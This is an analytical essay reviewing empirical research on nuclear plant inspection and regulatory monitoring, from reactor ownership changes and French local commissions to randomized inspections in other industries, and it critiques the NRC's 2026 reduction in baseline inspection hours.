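Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that utilities kept. For example, if scrams had fallen from 1.2 to 0.7 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.6 at the others, the estimated effect of a sale would be 0.5 minus 0.4, or 0.1 fewer scrams a year. Permanent differences between the groups and changes that affected both equally cancel out. The method fails if the groups would have diverged even without the sales, for example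 because utilities tended to sell reactors after a run of bad years.

The study used four measures of safety: initiating events (mostly scrams), fires, escalated enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to those that were not sold, after adjustment for differences in technology and size. But in a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) called the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent, though the results held up in several versions of the analysis.

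Such estimates can be noisy. Suppose there are 50 sold reactors and 50 others, each averaging 0.8 scrams a year, and the data cover five years before the sales and ten years after. Even if the counts vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution, a drop in scrams would have to be at least about 21% to be statistically significant. If each reactor averages one fire every 20 years, a drop in fires would have to be at least about 62%.

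The sold reactors also ran more. Hausman cites the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, used more years of data and also found a substantial increase. The extra running time makes the scram results more favourable. If a reactor went from running 80% of the time to 90%, an unchanged number of scrams per year would mean 11% fewer per hour of operation.

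Radiation exposure is different, because an owner who shortens outages may reduce the total dose by doing less repair work. Less repair work could reflect better planning, but it could also mean the owner postponed maintenance, as critics of the sales feared.

### The replication

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found that the effect on initiating events became much smaller and less significant after they corrected several problems with the data and method. The effect was insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out just 2008 and 2009.

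The second check, which drops only 2008 and 2009, is more damaging. The first check uses only data from before 2008, which cover about six years after the median sale in 2001, and better management might take longer than that to reduce scrams. Slow improvement should still be visible in the second check, which keeps the years after 2009. The smaller sample also explains little, since in the example with 100 reactors, dropping two of the ten later years would widen the margin of error by only about 4%. The estimate must have depended heavily on those two years, unless it was barely significant to begin with.

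In Hausman's defence, a critic can weaken almost any result based on rare events by looking for the two years that matter most. Hausman responded to Lei and Tsai in a published reply, *Comment* (2019). Their replication also covered only initiating events, and an insignificant effect doesn't prove that there was no effect. The best-supported conclusion is that the sold reactors produced more electricity without a clear increase in scrams, with only weak evidence that they became safer.

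### Enforcement against new owners

Escalated enforcement is the most doubtful of Hausman's four measures, because it depends on what inspectors find and how the NRC responds. If inspectors treated new owners differently, the number of enforcement actions could change even if safety at the plant didn't.

Inspectors who worried about cost-cutting might inspect a sold plant more closely, so enforcement could rise even while the plant improved. Conversely, if the new owner commits just as many violations but is better at persuading the NRC that they are minor, enforcement will fall without any gain in safety.

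The timing of the sales makes this worse, because the NRC changed its oversight system in 2000, close to the date of the median sale. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of the new system only if the system changed enforcement equally for sold and unsold reactors. Southeastern states mostly kept their regulated utilities, so the sold reactors were concentrated in other NRC regions. If the regional offices adapted to the new system in different ways, the resulting differences in enforcement could look like an effect of ownership. Headquarters limits regional differences by reviewing escalated cases, but it can do so only after someone in the region has found the problem.

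### What the sales can show about inspection

The NRC inspected both groups of reactors, so even a precise estimate would have measured the effect of ownership rather than inspections. It also wouldn't have isolated the profit motive, because a sale could bring new managers and put a plant in a larger fleet, and GAO's figures suggest that fleet plants have fewer small problems.

Hausman's explanation for a possible improvement in safety is that owners in a competitive market lose revenue whenever a plant shuts down, so they have a strong reason to avoid safety problems that lead to long shutdowns. Hausman notes that this mechanism relies heavily on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold under less stringent regulation.

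Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 of operating profit per megawatt-hour. A day of full output is worth $480,000, and a 30-day shutdown costs $14.4 million. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a defect, and finding it would lead to such a shutdown, the owner's expected loss would be $2.9 million. A $2 million repair would be worth making. If the chance of detection fell to 10%, the expected loss would be $1.4 million, and the owner would save money by leaving the defect alone.

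In this example, competition makes inspection more effective because each discovery costs the owner more. Competition also makes the owner respond more to a cut in inspection. Hausman's data can't be used to test either effect, because they contain no comparison between sold reactors under strict inspection and those under lax inspection.

The profit motive has other limits. An owner's liability for a catastrophic accident is capped, so its financial incentive to prevent one is too weak. An owner about to close a plant has little future profit to lose and may skip repairs. Hausman suggests that the regulator would be especially important in that case.

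One American study, by Amore and colleagues, compares inspectors. An earlier version found that plants farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and staff who were less well trained for emergencies, even though every plant had resident inspectors. In the later version, they estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raised emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. They valued this gain at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry.

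That is roughly $13 million per reactor for a very small change in scores, so the scores alone are not enough to support the dollar figure. The link with experience is more plausible, but distance isn't a clean natural experiment, because a remote plant may have trouble attracting skilled workers for the same reasons that the NRC has trouble sending experienced inspectors there.

### France's local commissions

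The French study examines monitoring itself, though not by government inspectors. One company, EDF, owned all 58 French reactors at the time. Plant managers must report "significant safety events" to the national nuclear safety authority. Most of these events are minor departures from safety standards. The authority inspects plants, sometimes at random, and its inspectors read the paperwork on problems that managers decided not to report.

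Since 2006, the law has also required every Department (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant to fund a local commission. At least half of the members are elected officials, and the rest include environmentalists, union members from the plant and other local citizens. They are unpaid and cannot punish anyone. They question the plant's managers two or three times a year, usually with the press invited. Better-funded commissions can also hire independent experts, for example to measure radioactivity in nearby streams.

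Bizet and colleagues used a commission's annual budget as a measure of how closely it monitored its plant. The budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000 and averaged about €52,000. Not every commission could supply its accounts, so the study covers 50 of the 58 reactors and 234 reactor-years, about half of the possible reactor-years from 2008 to 2015.

A simple comparison of budgets with reports would be misleading, because a commission that suspects managers of hiding problems may demand more money. Larger budgets would then be associated with fewer reports even if monitoring made managers more open. Without correcting for this, larger budgets were associated with slightly fewer reports.

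The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that shifts the budget but has no other connection to the plant's reports. They chose the error in each Department's forecast of its own operating revenue. A Department that collects more tax than it expected tends to give its commission more money. Officials learn the final figures about a year late, so the researchers looked for an effect on the budget two years after the error.

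If one such surprise raises a commission's budget by €10,000 and the plant then reports 1.3 more events per reactor, the estimated effect is 0.13 extra reports per €1,000. The calculation uses only the budget change caused by the surprise, so a commission's suspicions about its plant shouldn't affect the estimate.

### Safety care and willingness to report

An increase in reports could mean that more events happened, that staff noticed more of them or that managers reported more of those they knew about. In symbols:

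reports = E × ρ × z

E is the number of events, ρ (rho) is the share that staff notice, and z is the share of noticed events that managers report. If staff notice 80% of 20 events and managers report 75% of those noticed, the plant files 12 reports. It would file 13.6 if managers reported 85% instead, or if the number of events rose to about 23.

Automatic shutdowns help distinguish more careful operation from more open reporting. When a reactor trips, its electrical output stops at once, so staff can't miss it and managers can't conceal it. Both ρ and z are therefore 100%, and the number of reports equals the number of events. If monitoring made managers run their plants more carefully, automatic shutdowns should fall. If it only made them more willing to report problems, other reports should rise while shutdowns stay the same.

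Bizet and colleagues also used a model of the manager's choice. Reporting an event costs the manager α, perhaps because the authority will demand repairs. Let K be the penalty for each unreported event that an audit uncovers, multiplied by the chance of an audit. An audit would uncover some unpredictable share of all events. If s is the share the manager reports, reporting a little more is worthwhile until:

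α = K × (probability that an audit would uncover more than s)

If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, this gives s = 1 − α/K. With a reporting cost (α) of €40,000 and an expected penalty (K) of €100,000, a manager will report 60% of events. If a local commission makes concealment riskier, perhaps because a scandal would attract protests, and K rises to €125,000, the manager will report 68%. But if the commission mainly makes reporting more embarrassing, and α rises to €50,000 while K stays at €100,000, the share falls to 50%, so monitoring can increase concealment.

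Scandal is a realistic threat. In 2014, Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant after the public learned that its managers had understated how serious an incident was.

In the model, both changes also give managers more reason to prevent events, since each event becomes more costly. This effect can be much smaller than the effect on reporting. When K rises from €100,000 to €125,000, the share of events reported increases by 13%, but the expected cost of an event, including both reporting and possible penalties, rises by only 5%, from €32,000 to €33,600.

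### More reports, no clear gain in safety

These are the estimates from the strictest version of the analysis, which compares each reactor with itself in other years:

| Outcome | Yearly average per reactor | Change per extra €1,000 of budget | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported events | 12.9 | +0.13 | Only at the 10% level |
| Automatic shutdowns | 0.81 | +0.005 | No |
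| Unplanned use of safeguard systems | 0.21 | −0.028 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Output lost to overrunning maintenance | 4.8% | −0.01 points | No |
| Output lost to unexpected stops | 3.3% | −0.03 points | No |

Bizet and colleagues concluded that monitoring made managers comply better with the reporting rules but did not make them take significantly more care. They report the effect as both 1% more reports per €1,000 and 1% more per €2,000. The larger effect comes from the strictest version of the analysis. The smaller one matches versions that also compare different reactors with each other, where the estimate is 0.06 to 0.07 extra reports per €1,000.

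The finding on safety care is less certain than it looks. A rough calculation from the spread of the data gives a margin of error for automatic shutdowns of about 0.035 per €1,000, so the true effect could be anything from about 4% fewer shutdowns to 5% more. If monitoring had reduced shutdowns by 1% per €1,000, the same size as the change in reports, the study would probably not have detected it.

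This problem will get worse as plants improve. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* lists 15 automatic shutdowns across the whole French fleet that year, after a fourfold decline over two decades. If the average is 15 a year, the total will typically vary by about four through chance, so a 20% improvement would be hard to detect in a single year.

The result for safeguard systems is odd. These are emergency systems, such as the standby pump with the half-closed valve, and their unplanned use is rare and hard to hide. A real fall in such events would be a safety gain, contrary to the study's main conclusion. The researchers call the effect small, but 0.028 is 13% of the yearly average, which implies that an extra €8,000 would eliminate these events. A few more expert reports on stream water can't plausibly do that. More likely, the method is unreliable for rare events, or something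 other than the commissions was changing at the same time.

Automatic shutdowns also don't measure every kind of care. The study assumes that managers who become more careful prevent all types of events equally. A manager could check standby valves more often without affecting the number of shutdowns, and the study would find no change in care. It can't distinguish managers who report more from staff who notice more. Bizet and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that monitoring improved "transparency", meaning detection and reporting combined.

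### How good is the instrument?

An instrument is usable only if it changes the budget by a measurable amount, and economists often look for a test statistic above 10 as evidence that it does. The statistic was about 27 in the simpler versions of the French analysis. In the strictest version, which matters most, it was only 10.0, so the instrument barely passes.

The method also assumes that the forecast error affects reports only through the commission's budget. Bizet and colleagues note that Departments don't fund nuclear plants and that the commissions receive only about 0.01% of departmental spending, so officials would have little reason to distort a revenue forecast on their account. But whatever raises a Department's tax revenue could affect the plant in other ways. A large maintenance programme, for example, could bring contractors and business to the area and also cause more events,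 since most events happen during maintenance. The researchers adjusted for the number of maintenance days each year, which helps but may not capture how much work was done.

The 234 observations are also not all independent, because reactors at the same site share a commission, a budget and a forecast error. With 14 commissions for 50 reactors, the study covers roughly 65 commission-years, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the reported ones.

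The result also depends on how budgets enter the model. The main analysis assumes that an extra €1,000 has the same effect on a commission with €5,000 as on one with €190,000. It would be more natural to assume that a 10% increase has the same effect on both, which means using the logarithm of the budget. When the researchers tried this with the strictest comparison, one method gave an estimate with a margin of error too large to be useful, and another gave a negative estimate. They attribute this to the instrument, which doesn't predict the logarithm of the budget well.

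*Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"*, by the economist Sylvain Chabé-Ferret (2017), raised a different concern about a draft that used the number of Green party candidates as its instrument. Chabé-Ferret suggested that commissions might have large budgets where plants are big and old, which would create a false link between budgets and events. The strictest version of the later analysis deals with most of this, because a reactor's size doesn't change and the model adjusts for age. The draft also found a small increase in reporting and no deterrence, and it is somewhat reassuring that two quite different instruments gave similar results.

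Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2020) returned to the question in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, using a much longer record of departures from safety, radiological and environmental standards that starts in 1978, three years before the first commissions. They again found a significant increase in compliance with reporting rules and "little or no direct effect on safety". The *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* published the study under the same title in 2022. The direction of the effect on reporting is therefore fairly credible, but the figure of 1% per €1,000 or €2,000 isn't precise enough to use in setting a budget.

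### Why more reported incidents can be good news

Bizet and colleagues (2017) estimated that if France had divided the same total budget equally among the commissions in 2014, reports would have risen from 11.9 to 13.6 per reactor, or 82 more events across 48 reactors. In their model, this 14% increase comes entirely from greater openness, though someone who saw only the totals might reasonably conclude that French plants had become more dangerous.

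Greater openness is useful because French reactors share only three main designs, so a fault at one plant is often a sign of the same fault at many others. Suppose a badly designed valve causes minor events at three plants, and the safety authority needs at least two reports to recognise the pattern. If managers report 60% of events, the authority has a 65% chance of receiving enough reports. If they report 68%, the chance is 76%. Once it recognises the pattern, the authority can have EDF replace the valve at every reactor of that design.

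The French study could not have detected this benefit. It compares safety at reactors whose commissions had more money with safety at reactors whose commissions had less. If a report from a closely monitored plant leads to a repair across the fleet, the poorly monitored plants become safer too, and the difference between the two groups doesn't change.

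## What randomised and rotated inspections show in other industries

None of the nuclear studies, from Feinstein's in 1989 to the French work on local commissions, assigned inspections at random. The NRC targets its extra inspections, so the amount of inspection a reactor gets is not random. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) gave two examples of research on random inspections, one on workplace safety in California and the other on tax audits in Denmark.

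In other industries, researchers have used lotteries, staff changes and the weather to separate the effects of inspections from the reasons they were carried out. But most of the harms they measured are frequent and easy to see, while reactor safety depends heavily on hidden defects in equipment that seldom runs.

### Random inspections and workplace injuries

California's workplace safety agency picks some of the firms it inspects at random from industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms, using data from 1996 to 2006. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region, had at least 10 employees and had gone at least two years without an inspection.

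The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which don't depend on what an inspector notices. After an inspection, injuries fell 9.5% relative to the comparison firms and the cost of claims fell 26%, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study. The researchers found no change in sales, employment or the firms' chances of survival.

If both figures are right, the average claim became about 18% cheaper, so inspections may have prevented severe injuries especially. But a few very expensive claims can change the total a lot, so the cost figure is probably less reliable than the injury figure. Levine (2012) told Congress that these inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a conclusion that depends on the cost figure.

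The study was also not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers never saw the list from which the agency drew firms to inspect, so they couldn't compare the firms it drew with those it passed over. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip visits, so some comparison firms may have been randomly selected but not inspected. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

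This is still good evidence that ordinary government inspections can prevent harm, and not just produce citations. It is less useful for deciding how many hours the NRC should spend at a plant. The Californian firms went from no recent inspection to one, and the first visit in years probably finds the easiest problems. The NRC is choosing between more and fewer hours at plants where its inspectors already work every day.

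An effect of this size would also be very hard to detect at reactors. If the NRC gave extra inspections to a random half of the 95 reactors, and each reactor would otherwise have 0.8 scrams a year, a 9.5% drop in scrams would take more than 20 years to become statistically significant. Even then, the trial would provide little evidence about defects like the half-closed valve on a standby pump.

The NRC could run such a trial and still target its inspections by listing the plants that might benefit from an extra one and choosing among them by lottery. In *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures describes a later trial by the same three researchers that took a similar approach. It tested a federal programme for workplaces whose injury rates were two to four times the national average.

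### Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. They traditionally hired and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

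Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions, and they randomly assigned about half to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
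- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they filed fewer false reports under the new one. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not simply attract more honest ones.

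Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants improved most, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

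NRC inspectors already have much of this independence, because they are government employees and a licensee can't replace them with someone more lenient. The repeat readings are more relevant to the NRC. If a second team examined a random sample of the equipment that a resident inspector had just checked, the agency could estimate how much the resident had missed.

For example, suppose the resident finds 12 defects and the second team, working independently on the same equipment, finds 10, including six that the resident also found. This suggests that the resident detects 60% of defects and that there are 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

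The resident inspector and the second team would both have to finish before the licensee repaired anything, or the second team would miss defects that the resident had already reported. The estimate would also be too optimistic if both tended to find the same obvious defects, and it would leave out any defect that neither could see, such as corrosion under insulation or an error in an old calculation. Gujarat's engineers had an easier job because they could repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney.

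The Gujarat results apply more directly to the performance indicators that licensees compile for the NRC, which the NRC's inspectors are no longer required to check. Gujarat's regulator could already decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, but that threat had little effect while nobody repeated their readings. American licensees may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, but the NRC will find it harder to tell whether they are if its inspectors don't check the indicators.

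### More inspectors and more sanctions, but no clear fall in accidents

Offshore oil and gas platforms resemble reactors more closely, because they too rely on safety devices that stay idle until something goes wrong. Government inspectors watch the operator test these devices to see whether each one trips when it should. They visit every platform in the Gulf of Mexico at least once a year, and the size of the team varies between visits.

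A simple comparison of large and small teams would be misleading if the agency sent more inspectors to platforms it considered dangerous. In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) avoided this problem by using changes in team size caused by the weather. Inspectors travel by helicopter, and when strong winds closed only part of a district, those who couldn't reach their own platforms joined colleagues elsewhere. Some platforms therefore got an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their condition.

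The researchers studied 2,008 annual inspections in the Lake Jackson district in Texas from October 2003 to September 2010, with an average of 1.36 inspectors per team. They used differences in wind speed across the district as their instrument. Wind on the day before or after an inspection had no relation to team size, which supports the method.

Inspectors could issue a warning, shut down a piece of equipment or stop production on the whole platform. The table shows the estimated effect of adding one inspector, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

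| Outcome | Average per inspection | Change with one more inspector | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 0.455 | +0.176 | −1.27 to +1.63 |
| Equipment shutdowns | 0.483 | +0.516 | −0.70 to +1.73 |
| Platform shutdowns | 0.034 | +0.252 | +0.02 to +0.48 |
| Reported incidents in the next 6 months | 0.055 | −0.147 | −0.38 to +0.09 |
| Reported incidents in the next 12 months | 0.109 | −0.120 | −0.51 to +0.27 |

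Only the increase in platform shutdowns is statistically significant. An extra inspector may notice more, and may also make it easier to resist pressure from platform workers, who have reportedly said things like "there goes my bonus" to discourage inspectors from writing up a violation.

Muehlenbachs and colleagues recommend larger teams even if the agency has to make fewer inspections. They calculate that moving an inspector from a solo visit to someone else's team loses about 0.021 platform shutdowns and adds 0.252, twelve times as many. But at the bottom of the plausible range, the gain is also about 0.021, so the agency would issue no more shutdowns than before.

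It is much less clear whether the extra sanctions made platforms safer. The researchers think they probably did, because the estimated drop in incidents is large. But it is too large to take literally, because the drop over six months is nearly three times the average number of incidents, and a platform can't have fewer than zero. The estimates are probably this large because incidents are rare and the data are noisy. Operators report the incidents themselves, so stricter inspections could also lead them to report more, as closer monitoring seems to have done at French reactors.

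If a reactor site lost one of its two resident inspectors, findings might likewise fall not only because one person sees less than two, but also because the remaining inspector felt less able to challenge the licensee. The offshore results suggest that team size can affect what inspectors do about violations, but they don't show whether a larger team prevents accidents.

### Does familiarity help or dull an inspector?

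The NRC also has to decide how long a resident inspector should stay at one plant. By 2013 it was moving residents every seven years. A resident who has spent years at a plant knows its equipment and staff, but may have stopped noticing some of its problems.

Jin and Lee used 426,831 unannounced restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 to study inspectors' familiarity with the restaurants they inspect. The data cover 358 inspectors and almost 61,000 restaurants. In 27% of the inspections, the inspector had never visited the restaurant before. Inspectors on a first visit cited an average of 9.4 violations, 27% more than returning inspectors did.

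The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for differences between restaurants, between inspectors and over time. A newcomer still cited 17.5% more critical violations and 12.7% more non-critical ones than an inspector on a second visit. Each further visit by the same inspector reduced citations by only about 1% to 2%, so most of the drop came between the first and second visits.

Florida did not assign restaurant inspectors at random. Inspectors usually worked near home, and many changes of inspector happened because someone had retired or been hired. Jin and Lee found broadly similar results when they used only the changes linked to local retirements and hiring, which an individual restaurant couldn't influence.

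The researchers think newcomers had fresher eyes. Part of their evidence is that the gap was wider where the previous inspector had been visiting for longer. They found little sign that restaurants had learned what their usual inspector cared about and neglected everything else. Corruption is also an unlikely explanation, since only 1.6% of routine inspections led to a fine and a separate branch of the agency set the amount.

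New inspectors could find more defects even if they were no better than the ones they replaced. In a hypothetical restaurant with 100 lasting defects, each inspector can recognise a different 60% of them. The first inspector finds 60, and the owner fixes them. If the same inspector returned, they would find none of the remaining 40, but a new inspector would find about 24, leaving about 16 hidden.

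The offshore data also allow a test of inspector familiarity. In 2003 the agency closed its Corpus Christi office and ran all inspections in the area from Lake Jackson, so less familiar inspectors began visiting the platforms there. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), another version of the study by Muehlenbachs and colleagues, compared these platforms with those in the rest of the Gulf, using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006.

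After the closure, the average number of earlier visits by the same inspector fell by 0.88 relative to other districts. Equipment shutdowns rose by 0.23 per inspection, an increase of about 60%. Reported incidents increased everywhere but by less in the affected area, which might mean that unfamiliar inspectors made platforms safer.

The timing casts doubt on this explanation. Familiarity dropped soon after the office closed, but in the year-by-year estimates, equipment shutdowns were significantly higher only in 2009 and 2010. The Lake Jackson office may also have been stricter to begin with, just as some NRC regions write up more minor problems than others. The 2015 revision omits the familiarity test.

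Neither study shows that the NRC should move its resident inspectors more often. A restaurant inspector visits about twice a year and can see most of a kitchen in one visit, but a new resident at a reactor has to learn hundreds of systems and until then may miss problems the previous resident would have recognised. Jin and Lee also measured citations rather than food poisoning, so some of the extra violations may have had little effect on safety.

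General experience differs from familiarity with a plant, since a veteran inspector can be new to the site. In Florida, inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections cited 18% to 27% more violations than others did. But at American reactors, Amore and colleagues linked more experienced inspectors to better emergency training scores. Experience may help more at a reactor because a reactor is much harder to understand than a kitchen.

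The NRC's rotation rule could provide better evidence. When a resident inspector leaves because of the seven-year limit, the timing has little to do with the plant's condition. Researchers could compare how findings changed after these departures with how they changed at plants where the resident stayed. If findings rose when a new resident arrived and then declined, the newcomer was probably noticing problems that the previous resident had missed. If findings fell and then rose again, the newcomer may have needed time to learn the plant, or may have been a weaker inspector who let violations build up.

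## The NRC's own evidence and its 2026 cut in inspection hours

The NRC calls the 38% cut the biggest change to its oversight of reactors since the current system began in 2000. The cut took effect at every site within a few months, so no plants remain under the old hours for comparison. Anyone judging the cut has to rely heavily on the agency's own records.

The staff were working under instructions to lighten the programme. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear power, directed the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to "reduce unnecessary burdens". King's paper (SECY-26-0014) followed on 6 February 2026. The five-member Commission that heads the agency approved most of it on 25 March.

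### The case for the cut

King compares recent years with the early years of the oversight system:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident sequence precursors | Yearly number down about 60% over 25 years |
| Scrams | Yearly average since 2020 about half that of the first five years |
| Greater-than-Green findings | Yearly average since 2015 about 70% below 2000–2014 |
| Performance indicators worse than Green | Yearly average for 2015–2024 86% below 2000–2014 |
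| Baseline inspection hours per site | 2,165 a year in 2000 and 2,012 recently, down 7% |

Thirteen reactors have shut since 2000 and four have started or restarted. King found essentially the same trends per operating reactor, so closures don't explain the improvement.

Performance had improved much more than inspection hours had fallen, and King concluded that plants now need less inspection. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* makes the same argument. The trends don't determine how large the cut should be, and King concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours a given level of performance requires. The staff arrived at the 38% cut by reviewing the procedures one at a time, using past findings, risk and surveys of inspectors.

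| Area | Hours per site per year before | Proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem identification, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

*Staff Requirements*, by the Commission's acting secretary (Herrera, 2026), records two changes the Commission made to the staff's plan. The staff wanted a 175-hour engineering team inspection every year, but the Commission decided on every three years. The staff also wanted to stop routine team inspections of corrective action programmes, but the Commission kept a smaller version, also every three years.

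According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the engineering change removes about 117 more hours a year and the PI&R change restores about 35. That would bring the total to roughly 1,160 hours, 42% below the old level, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, published after the vote, gives 38%. Obadina and Siwy say the 117 hours can be used for higher-priority oversight, so some may return as other inspections.

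These hours are only part of the NRC's work at a plant. The NRC counted about 5,960 hours of inspection and assessment per operating reactor in fiscal 2024, or about 10,400 per site. If nothing else changed, losing 773 baseline hours would reduce the site total by about 7%.

### Falling counts and steady hours

The trends fit the view that plants no longer need so much inspection. They fit equally well with the view that inspection helped make plants safer and still does. Here are two imaginary industries with the same record of 20 serious events in 2000 and 8 today:

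| | Events in 2000 | Events today | Events after a 38% cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection prevents nothing | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Inspection prevents half of all events | 20 (would have been 40) | 8 (would have been 16) | 11 |

The last column assumes that prevention falls in proportion to inspection hours, so inspectors prevent 31% of the 16 events instead of 50%. Data from before the cut can't distinguish the two industries, because hours hardly changed.

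A stronger version of King's argument doesn't assume that inspection is useless. In the second industry, inspectors prevented 20 events a year in 2000 and prevent only 8 now. They are just as effective as before, but each hour of inspection prevents 60% fewer events because fewer problems arise. A regulator could reasonably spend some of those hours elsewhere, but it would first need an estimate of how many events inspectors still prevent, which King doesn't provide.

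Another NRC analyst drew nearly the opposite conclusion from precursors. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, and found no significant trend. We can't tell from the counts whether Hunter was right to take the absence of any increase as a sign that existing oversight remained effective, or King was right to take the longer decline as a reason to reduce it.

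There has also been no trend since 2015, so most of the improvement is at least a decade old. Failures of emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid connection fails, have recently become more common, producing 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024 and equalling the highest three-year total on record. Their increase over the full decade wasn't statistically significant, so it may be chance.

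Part of the long decline came from plants becoming better able to withstand failures, rather than from fewer failures. King attributes much of the fall in greater-than-Green findings to modifications that made any given failure less dangerous, and Weaver mentions equipment that plants added after Fukushima. If a broken generator once raised the probability of core damage by two in a million, and a portable backup now reduces that increase to 0.8 in a million, the same fault no longer counts as a precursor. Such changes make plants safer and missed violations less dangerous, provided the backup works, but they don't show whether staff commit fewer violations.

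### Findings per hour in 1980 and 2026

To choose what to trim, the staff looked at how many findings each procedure had produced, in total and per hour of inspection. King acknowledges that an inspection can be valuable even if it finds nothing, but the staff paid particular attention to procedures with consistently few findings. In its public explanation, the NRC goes further and seems to equate findings with safety benefits, describing areas that used many hours for "very few findings or safety benefits".

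The agency had tried a similar measure decades earlier. *Allocation of NRC Inspection Effort to Risk-Related Activities in Nuclear Power Plants* (Lynch, Bradley and colleagues, 1980), a report from the government's Sandia Laboratories, divided the hours spent on each procedure by the number of noncompliances found. The data for inspectors based in the regional offices covered 1976 to 1978.

| Inspection | Hours per noncompliance |
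|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 17 |
| Operators' requalification training | 20 |
| Emergency planning | 22 |
| Radiation protection | 24 |
| Design changes | 41 |
| All regional inspections of operating plants | 48 |
| Regional inspections during startup tests | 87 |
| All resident inspections | 165 |
| Regional inspections before startup | 374 |

Lynch and colleagues suggested more inspection in areas where noncompliances took little effort to find, including the first four in the table. In 2026 the NRC cut inspections of emergency preparedness by more than half, inspections of radiation protection by over a third, and the samples of operator training and tests by 50%, partly because inspectors had found few problems in those areas.

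Plants may well have improved in these areas, but the early yields also depended on what inspectors counted as a noncompliance. Of the 248 noncompliances in environmental protection, 172 were "deficiencies", the least serious of three grades, and today's inspectors might not record many of them. Findings per hour also favour areas where small lapses are easy to see and write up over areas where an inspector may need a week of calculations to find one error.

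Lynch and colleagues wrote that an inspection's yield could be low because the inspection was poor at finding problems or because there were few to find. They recommended revising or reducing the inspection, without a way to tell which was appropriate. When they reread the procedures with unusually high or low yields, they mostly found nothing to explain the difference.

Deterrence is a third explanation. In each row below, inspectors find one violation a year. The last two columns show what happens if the NRC halves inspection hours, assuming both detection and deterrence fall by half.

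| Reason for the low yield | Violations | Found | Missed | Found after the cut | Missed after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few defects | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Strong deterrence (10 violations without inspection) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Weak detection | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Halving the inspection hours does little harm if defects are scarce. It also does little additional harm if detection is weak, but in that case the plant has nine hidden violations that a better inspection might find. If inspection was deterring violations, halving the hours increases the number missed more than thirteenfold. It also increases the number found, so the procedure would look more productive just after the NRC had weakened it.

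The NRC didn't apply the yield criterion everywhere. Resident inspectors had one of the worst yields in 1980, with 21 noncompliances in 3,458 hours. That sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a rate only a third of the regional inspectors'. Residents were still the part of the programme that the staff decided to protect in 2026, because they watch the plant daily and respond quickly to events.

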